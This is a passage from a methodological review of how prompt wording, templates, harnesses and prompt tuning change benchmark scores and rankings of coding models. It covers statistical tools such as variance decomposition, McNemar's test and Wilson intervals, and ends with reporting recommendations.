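| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% |

Every model did worse, by 6.4 points on average. Six of the seven also cost more per task, which suggests that they searched for the missing information without always finding it. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, and the other models kept their relative order. Kendall's W for the two rankings is 0.95.

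The change matters to a buyer because Qwen3.7 Plus costs about 2.5 times as much per task as MiMo V2.5 Pro, but the change is less certain than the paper suggests. The text reports a significant shift of 3.7 points in the gap between the two models, while the figures in the table give a shift of 1.5 points.

To separate style from content, Kim and colleagues also rewrote issues in a casual style while keeping all the information. Across four models, this changed the average result by 0.0 points for bug fixes and −1.8 for feature requests, and none of the eight comparisons was significant. Leaving out the expected behaviour lowered the success rate on bug fixes by 8 points, while leaving out reproduction steps or details of the user's system made no measurable difference.

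The agents coped well with rewording but not with under-specification. The agent loop probably helps little with missing requirements, because SWE-bench agents cannot see the tests that decide the outcome, and code that does the wrong thing without raising an error leaves them no error to fix. The study did not include the leading models of its time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, so it leaves open whether they guess missing requirements better.

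Agents also read instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that describe a project's conventions. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which the file included an instruction to begin every function with a certain comment. McMillan varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the instruction, the number of files, and whether another file contradicted the instruction. None of these had a detectable effect on how often the agent complied.

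The experiment could reliably detect a 15-point change, but had only a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of file length. The type of coding task mattered more, with compliance differing by 26 points between two of the tasks. The experiment measured compliance with one simple rule, not whether the code worked.

Evidence on whether files like AGENTS.md help agents is mixed. According to *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), Gloaguen and colleagues found that the files did not significantly raise agents' success rates and increased costs by over 20%. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that agents used fewer tokens and finished faster with such a file. Including a file in a benchmark could change the ranking if it helps some agents and hinders others, but neither result shows that this happens.

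The software around the model is also a source of variation, because it contains its own prompts. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) kept one Qwen model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of the agent program Qwen Code on 50 SWE-bench tasks, twice per task. Each task is worth two percentage points per run, so small differences between neighbouring releases are hard to tell from noise. Still, the design illustrates that an agent's score depends on both the model and the program.

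Familiar cues in a repository may also raise agents' scores. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) found that agents did worse on SWE-bench Verified when the same repositories were represented differently. The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of these cues rather than to harder tasks. Replacing well-known function names in short exercises has a similar effect.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a score for how well agents withstand rewording in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The score is accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. The cap biases the average score slightly downward, because even if paraphrasing had no effect, noise would push about half of the ratios above 1, and capping those would leave an average below 1. They tested 15 models on two agent benchmarks and identified predictability and consistency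 between runs, rather than robustness to changed inputs, as the areas most in need of work.

### Succeeding every time

An average score can hide the fact that a model solves one version of a question and fails another. In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson looked for such gaps using 60 templates for Python coding questions. One template asks for the sum of the even numbers between two positions in a list, and a script fills in different positions. Changing a number changes the task, so this is not strictly prompt sensitivity, but every version should be about equally hard. All 22 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved some questions only for certain numbers.

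For current models, the best evidence comes from a test that is not about code. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The strictest score is the probability that four answers to each of the four questions, 16 in all, are correct. For a single question with c correct answers out of six, the probability that four randomly chosen answers are all correct is

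C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Five correct answers out of six give an ordinary score of 83%, but a score of 5/15, or 33%, on this measure. A group's score is the product of the values for its four questions.

| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, maths and algorithms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% |
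| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% |

The five averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be correct. On the text-only questions about mathematics and following rules, which are the closest to programming, the average was 96%. Most of the inconsistency came from reading images, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. The scores are also lower than they would be on a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel got wrong.

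Under the stricter score, only two pairs of neighbours among the 18 models swapped places, but the gaps grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 when all 16 answers had to be right. One reason the order stayed stable is that the models tended to fail on the same questions, which lowered their scores together. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors.

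A model's reasoning effort can matter far more than which prompt variant it gets. Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score on the mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% at high reasoning effort to 55.1% at low effort.

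## How to compare models so that the result does not depend on one prompt

A model's score on a single prompt template mixes four things: the model's average ability, how hard the template makes the tasks for every model, how well the template happens to suit this particular model, and sampling noise. Statisticians call the match between template and model an interaction. Suppose model A is 2 points better than model B on average over all reasonable templates, and a benchmark happens to use a template that suits B:

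| Part of the score | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all templates | 72 | 70 | +2 |
| This template is harder for every model | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| This template suits B better than A | −3 | +3 | −6 |
| Noise in this run | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Observed score | 65 | 68 | −3 |

The shared loss cancels out of the gap, but the interaction does not, and here it puts the weaker model ahead.

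In *MÖVE*, the German public-sector benchmark, prompt effects were mostly shared, and more specific prompts raised the average score on all three measures.

How much a small lead means depends on the size of the interaction. If it has a standard deviation of 3 points for each model, the gap between two models varies from template to template with a standard deviation of

√(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points

Averaging over ten templates divides this standard deviation by √10, to 1.3 points. Even without sampling noise, a model with a true lead of 2 points would trail on about 32% of single templates but in only 7% of ten-template averages, so a 2-point lead on one template is weak evidence that a model is better.

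A three-point effect is plausible for coding agents. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalysed 22,198 runs of 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The runs used six harnesses, the programs that supply an agent's system prompt, tools and loop. The interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's published intervals reflect only reruns of the same tasks, and they do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once Messing included the interaction and the variation between tasks, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Harnesses differ in more than wording, so prompts alone probably have a smaller effect.

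*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested five OpenAI models on HumanEval+, a benchmark of single functions, under 27 combinations of format, persona and urgency. The gap between a model's best and worst combination was 6.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 31.7 for o3-mini, so the prompt changed some models' scores more than others'. With the baseline prompt, o3-mini came last at 59.8%, but its best score, 91.5%, was the highest of the five models. Although each combination ran only once, noise of a few points cannot explain a range of 31.7. Answers that the scoring script could not read might explain it. GPT-4 32k, for example, produced such answers when it stopped before writing any code.

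### Which prompts to include

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) made the original case for testing models with many prompts in *State of What Art?*. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote an average of more than 200 versions of the instruction for each of 25 language tasks, and up to 16 open models of the time answered 100 examples per version. The model rankings agreed strongly across versions on only two of the 25 tasks, as measured by Kendall's W, which Pan and colleagues later applied to code.

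The prompt that comes with a benchmark can skew the results. In a smaller test of four OpenAI models, the original instructions beat the estimated average of the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. This may be because the models had seen the originals in training, since Mizrahi and colleagues cite research showing that models do better on instructions they were trained on. A comparison should therefore include the original template as one prompt in the sample rather than use it as the standard for the others.

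Paraphrased prompts need checking, especially when a comparison uses only a few. Mizrahi and colleagues read the machine-written instructions and judged 90% correct for one benchmark and 84% for another. Removing the faulty ones barely changed the model rankings, so they concluded that hand-checking may be unnecessary. That holds for an average over about 200 versions, where one bad prompt has little weight, but in a set of five it can dominate the result. Messing wrote five templates for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but one omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they gave an answer. With the four valid templates, prompts explained 2.7% of the variance of the estimated score. Including the fifth and counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised that share to 70%.

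Messing requires every template to keep the same task, inserted data, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using models as raters, suggests varying the role description, the order of the rating criteria and also the output format, which Messing keeps fixed. For code, a fixed answer format is safer, since changing the format alone can change scores. Switching from direct answers to chain-of-thought is better treated as a separate experiment.

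Nearly identical paraphrases hide how much a model's results vary with wording, so Kishore advises using six to ten versions that differ in irrelevant features and having two experts confirm beforehand that they are equivalent. For SQL, one useful check is whether the same reference query correctly answers every version of a question.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TREAT*, applied the idea to code with 26 models. For each task they took an established template, had GPT-4o paraphrase it twice, and checked the paraphrases by hand. When the usual script could not find the code in an answer, a language model extracted it. Scores for code reasoning and translation were stable across the three prompts, while scores for test generation and code review varied more. Three templates is a small sample, though. If the interaction between model and prompt has a standard deviation of 3 points, the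 gap between two models, averaged over three templates, would still have a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

### More prompts or more repeats

Suppose a researcher can afford ten runs of a benchmark per model. The interaction has a standard deviation of 3 points, and sampling noise has one of 1.3, the average for the ten models in HEPToolBench. With V templates and R repeats of each, the gap between two models has the variance

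2 × (3² / V + 1.3² / (V × R))

| Use of the ten runs | Standard deviation of the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 template, 10 repeats | 4.3 |
| 2 templates, 5 repeats | 3.1 |
| 5 templates, 2 repeats | 2.0 |
| 10 templates, 1 repeat | 1.5 |

All four designs average out the noise equally well because each has ten runs, but only additional templates reduce the interaction. In this formula, a repeat never helps more than a new template, although a new template takes time to check.

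Kishore shows the same pattern with simulated ratings of 120 short texts. A coefficient from 0 to 1 measures how consistently the scores would rank the texts under other acceptable prompts and models. It was 0.74 for one prompt, one model and one run. Five repeats raised it to 0.78, while four prompts with one run each raised it to 0.84. Agreement between repeats of the same setup was above 0.9 throughout, so a researcher who looked only at repeats would have thought the scores very reliable.

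A few repeats are still necessary. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a design with a single run cannot measure its own noise, because the interaction and the noise appear as one quantity. Repeating one unchanged template several times is enough for a rough estimate. The paper also gives a formula for the smallest difference between two systems that is detectable at the 95% level:

smallest difference ≈ 1.96 × √(2 × error variance of one system's average)

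In the example, ten templates with one run each give an error variance of 3²/10 + 1.3²/10 = 1.07 and a smallest detectable difference of 2.9 points, compared with 9.1 points for one template. Lowering the smallest detectable difference to 2 points would take 21 templates, and a true lead of exactly 2 points would still pass the threshold only about half the time.

Suppose model A's lead over model B on ten prompt templates is 5, −1, 4, 7, −3, 2, 0, 6, −2 and 2 points. The average lead is 2 points, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Dividing the standard deviation by √10 gives a standard error of 1.1, and the 95% interval for the average lead runs from −0.5 to 4.5. A scored higher on average, but the interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no lead. The interval accounts for variation between templates but not between tasks, and including both would make it wider.

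A researcher should usually run all the available tasks before adding prompt versions. On MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated score, and Messing found it best to add prompt versions only after using every question. Asking every question three times with one prompt, instead of varying the prompt, produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. Prompt wording mattered even less in a safety test scored by other models, so Messing recommends a small pilot to find out where the variation comes from.

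Adding more tasks cannot make up for using only one prompt template. In a simulation using judgments of chatbot answers, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time were computed from a single prompt and a single judging model. With 2,000 comparisons, they contained it only 78% of the time because they had narrowed around the result of that one setup.

To reduce the number of answers needed from the OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues drew a random template for each example. A benchmark of 164 tasks then needs only 164 answers per model, but the score averages over all the templates. Both models should get the same template for each task, so that their results can be compared task by task. With ten templates, however, each one covers only about 16 tasks, too few to show which template is good.

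### Average, best or worst score

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on its use. A company that will put a model behind one fixed template cares about its best template, while the developer of a general model should report the average. For a product in which users write their own prompts, they propose a combined score:

best × (1 − (best − average))

On a task about rhyming words, the open models Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B tied for the highest best score, at 0.74, but their averages over all paraphrases were only 0.17 and 0.15. Their combined scores are therefore 0.32 and 0.30. A steadier model with a best score of 0.50 and an average of 0.48 would have a combined score of 0.49.

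The best score across templates is biased upward, so Mizrahi and colleagues advise confirming it on new examples. The worst score is biased downward, and both biases grow with the number of templates. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest of ten will be about 4.6 points below the average and the lowest of a hundred about 7.5. Worst scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same number of templates. A fixed low percentile, such as the score that 90% of templates exceed, avoids most of this problem.

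The spread across templates also includes noise between runs. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 3.3 points across templates and 1.3 points across repeats of one template, the templates account for a standard deviation of √(3.3² − 1.3²) ≈ 3.0 points.

The average score across prompts, reported with its interval, is the most useful figure for ranking models, followed by the spread. The best score is useful to a buyer who will tune the prompt.

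### One shared prompt or a tuned prompt for each model

Giving every model the same template is simple, inexpensive and easy to repeat. However, the template can happen to suit some models better than others, and a benchmark designer may have written it while testing one particular model. Averaging over several shared templates reduces the influence of any one template, but it does not measure how well a model performs with a prompt written for it.

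Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, argue that companies tune prompts before they use a model, so tests for choosing a model should tune them too. They gave five anonymous models from 2024 a shared prompt on eight datasets, then had a prompt optimiser, with GPT-4o as critic, rewrite the instructions for each model. In one dataset, text-to-SQL, models write a JSON description of a database query. The scores are the average share of correct entries.

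| Model | Shared prompt | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| B | 64.2% | 64.3% |
| C | 66.2% | 67.4% |
| D | 62.7% | 59.8% |
| E | 62.5% | 72.6% |

Of the ten pairs of models, five kept their order and five reversed it, so the rank correlation is zero. Model E went from fourth place to first. On at least one question, its original answer contained valid JSON surrounded by explanations, which crashed the scoring program and earned 0%. The tuned prompt told it to return only JSON. A more tolerant scorer might have given E part of its gain without tuning.

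The experiment also shows how tuning can go wrong. The text-to-SQL set had only 56 examples, all of which were in the test. The optimiser used 47 of them for training and 7 for validation, so it had access to nearly all the test examples. Sadjoli and colleagues also ran each optimisation only once. In the table of scores, the MMLU rows repeat the results for a set of school mathematics problems, so the MMLU figures are unusable.

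Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested six models on seven benchmarks of reasoning and medical questions, using prompt optimisers that never had access to the test questions. Choosing the best of five prompting methods for each model changed the ranking on five benchmarks. The average gap between the top two models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shrank from 6 points to 3. Most of the change came from chain-of-thought prompting, which needs no tuning. Averaged over models and benchmarks, it raised accuracy from 61.4% to 66.2%, and the optimisers reached 66.3%. But the researchers picked each model's best method by its test score, so the tuned scores are still somewhat too high.

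A model's score after prompt tuning also depends on how much the original prompt limited the model's performance. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook two models that had beaten it on the original prompt, while no optimiser improved GPT-5.6's average score. Two of the optimisers found no prompt better than the one they started with.

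Choosing a prompt with a small tuning set is unreliable. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* reports that with 50 mathematics questions, the prompt that ranked first most often did so in only about 40% of repeated evaluations. With 200 questions, the rankings were still far from perfectly stable.

Comparisons are distorted most when models get unequal prompt-tuning effort. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. Giving one model its best prompt and the others their default prompts was enough to change the leaderboard order. The gain from picking the best of K attempts is roughly the standard deviation of the scores times the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. That maximum is about 2.0 for 27 prompts, so if the standard deviation is 3 points, a developer would gain about 6 points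 without improving the model. Messing uses 27 because Meta tested that many private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, and published only the top scorer.

A comparison can report both a model's average score over a shared set of prompt templates and its score with a prompt tuned for that model. The average shows how the model does without prompt tuning. The tuned score shows what a user might get with effort, provided that every model gets the same optimiser and number of trials, and that the final score comes from tasks the optimiser never used.

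### McNemar's test

When two models, or two prompts, attempt the same tasks, the tasks that both pass or both fail say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the others. Suppose that prompt A solves 20 tasks that prompt B fails, and B solves 8 that A fails. If the prompts were equally good, each of these 28 tasks would be like a coin toss, and about 14 would go each way. The test statistic is

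(20 − 8)² / (20 + 8) = 144 / 28 = 5.14

The chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom gives a probability of about 0.02 for a result at least this uneven. For small counts, a common correction subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which gives a statistic of 4.32 and p = 0.04. The exact coin-toss calculation also gives p = 0.04.

The number of disagreements matters as much as the net gain. If A won 60 tasks and lost 48, the net gain would still be 12, but the statistic would be 144/108 = 1.33, with p = 0.25. The two scores alone don't show this difference. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports that prompt optimisation on a set of legal questions changed the total by one correct answer, while 13 to 17 individual results, about a third of the test set, switched.

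Researchers who run many such tests will find some significant differences by chance. To adjust for this, Aali and colleagues used a standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/m, and so on.

McNemar's test treats the tasks as the only source of chance, so if two models are compared on one template, a significant result shows only that one model was better with that template. The ten-template interval is needed to judge whether the lead holds for other templates. McNemar's test does suit questions about particular prompts, and *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) uses it this way to compare system prompts on coding tasks.

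### A Terraform study

*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, July 2026) is a good example of how to report a comparison on structured code. It tested seven strategies on 186 Terraform tasks, using Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Each script went through three checks in order. Terraform's `validate` command checked it against the provider's schema, `plan` worked out whether its parts fit together, and a policy written for each task tested whether the result did what the task intended. The table shows how far scripts from Qwen, the smallest model, got through these checks.

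| Strategy | Passed all three | Failed `validate` | Failed `plan` | Failed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompt only | 26 | 144 | 7 | 9 |
| Documentation added to the prompt in advance | 61 | 98 | 15 | 12 |
| Agent that searches the documentation | 85 | 66 | 14 | 21 |
| The same agent with tuned instructions | 99 | 57 | 11 | 19 |
| Up to three retries with error messages | 117 | 43 | 9 | 17 |

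A single pass rate would not show which checks scripts fail. Policy failures rose from 9 to as many as 21 while the overall results improved, because more scripts passed the earlier checks and reached the policy check.

Jouini reports a Wilson interval for each pass rate. For a share p of n tasks, with z = 1.96 for 95%, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a model solves 26 of 186 tasks, or 14.0%, the 95% Wilson interval for its pass rate is 9.7% to 19.7%. Unlike the usual "plus or minus" interval, the Wilson interval never extends below 0% or above 100%, which helps when a model solves very few tasks.

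The prompt optimiser GEPA raised the agent's pass rate from 45.7% to 53.2%. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, read the error messages from 80 trial runs and rewrote the instructions. The new prompt won 24 tasks and lost 10, and McNemar's test with continuity correction gives 13²/34 = 4.97 and p = 0.026. The Wilson intervals of the two versions overlap (38.7% to 52.9% and 46.1% to 60.3%), but they ignore the fact that both versions attempted the same tasks, so overlap alone does not show that the difference is insignificant. Jouini does not adjust for multiple tests, but the result would still pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure across the study's nine comparisons of retrieval methods and optimisers.

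Another optimiser, SIMBA, adds solved examples instead of rewriting instructions. It scored 45.2%, one task below the agent without tuning, but their results differed on 59 tasks. SIMBA did better on 29 of these and worse on 30.

The weak point is the tuning data. GEPA's training set had 124 tasks, exactly two-thirds of the 186 on which Jouini scored the result, and Jouini gave no separate figure for tasks outside the training set. Some of the learned rules are very specific, such as the exact identifier for one type of database, so they supply missing facts as much as better wording and may fit the training tasks better than new ones. A test on only the other 62 tasks would probably have been too small, because at the same rates GEPA would have won about 8 tasks and lost 3, which is not significant (p = 0.23). Separate tuning data are essential, but they require a larger benchmark.

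The study also shows how much a comparison of models can depend on the strategy used with them. With the chain-of-thought prompt alone, GPT-5.4 solved 62.4% of the tasks and Qwen solved 14.0%. With documentation and retries, Qwen solved 62.9%.

Requirements missing from the prompts also affected the scores. After GPT-4o had used its retries, 14 scripts still failed the policy check. When Jouini added the policy text to the prompt, 11 of them passed. Those policies required particular labels, such as a storage bucket named "example", that the task descriptions never mentioned.

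The study did each run once, at temperature 0, so it has no measure of run-to-run noise. McNemar's test does not remove that noise, and Jouini treats borderline results as suggestive.

### Using the variation to get better code

If rewording a prompt can break the generated program, another rewording may repair it. Akli, Akli and colleagues (2026), in *From Failing to Passing*, searched for general rewriting rules that do this. Each rule has a condition, an edit and an exception. For example, if a task states its limits in mathematical symbols, one rule rewrites them in plain English with the same numbers. The rules may restate or reorder information but not add any.

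An evolutionary search developed the rules from six hand-written ones. In each round, GPT-5-mini proposed changes to a set of rules based on which tasks the set had repaired or broken. The search kept an edited set only if it led to more correct solutions on 40 fresh tasks than the set it was based on. Of the 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, 655 were used for the search, 100 for choosing the final rules and 300 for the test. One run of the search without the hand-written rules improved the training results but not the test results, a difference that a study without separate test tasks would have missed.

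The researchers applied the rules only to tasks a model had already failed. On LiveCodeBench, the rules repaired 12% of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's failures and 22% of Codestral 22B's. The rules developed for Codestral also repaired 26 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 72 failures, compared with 20 when Claude received only its failed program and the error message.

Some of these repairs would have happened with any second attempt, and the experiment had no control with a random paraphrase. It also applied the rules only to failing programs, so it could not measure how often they break working ones. When Akli, Cordy and colleagues made LiveCodeBench prompts vaguer, 5% of the failing programs became correct. The learned rules repaired a clearly larger share, although on different models. In practice, a user also needs at least one test to know that the first program failed.

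He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, need no tests. Their method generates several programs for a task and chooses one by its behaviour:

1. Generate 18 programs, either by running one prompt repeatedly or by rewording it in 18 ways.
2. Run a fuzzer on one program. This tool invents inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code.
3. Run all 18 programs on these inputs.
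4. For each pair of programs, calculate the share of inputs on which their outputs differ.
5. Split the programs into two groups by these differences, and return the most typical program of the larger group.

The method is based on the idea that correct programs behave alike, while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways. It raised pass@1 on LiveCodeBench by 0.5 to 13.5 points. For GPT-4.1 nano, most of the gain came from the first few candidate programs. Pass@1 was 47.4% with one, 51.9% with four, 53.8% with eight and 54.4% with 18.

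Repeated sampling was a better source of variety than rewording. Over three runs on the newer problems, it beat the reworded prompts by 0.9 to 1.6 points for each of three models, and its results varied less. Some of the rewordings also changed the task, for example by adding requirements or a remark that the request has several interpretations. Repeated sampling also took less computation, because a server can process a shared prompt once. With Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, it used 1.1 million input tokens, compared with 6.9 million for the reworded prompts.

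The method fails when most programs share the same mistake. Richter and Papadakis found that this is more likely when the task description leaves out a requirement.

Rewrite rules and selection are part of the system around the model, like the compiler that turned GPT-5-mini's JSON forms into SQL. Comparisons should use the same rules and selection with every model or leave them out entirely.

### What a report should state

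A reader can judge a comparison of models if the report states:

- the full text of every template, where it came from, and who checked that it keeps the meaning
- the exact model versions and dates, with the temperature and reasoning settings
- the number of tasks, templates and repeats, and how much the score varies when an unchanged prompt runs again
- each model's average and spread across the templates
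- the gap between models, with an interval that includes the variation between templates
- the tasks won and lost for each pair, and the number of pairs tested
- how the script finds the code in an answer, and how many answers contained none that it could read
- for tuned prompts, the optimiser, the number of trials per model, and the score on tasks kept out of the tuning, next to the score with the shared prompts
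- any retries, rewriting or selection among several programs
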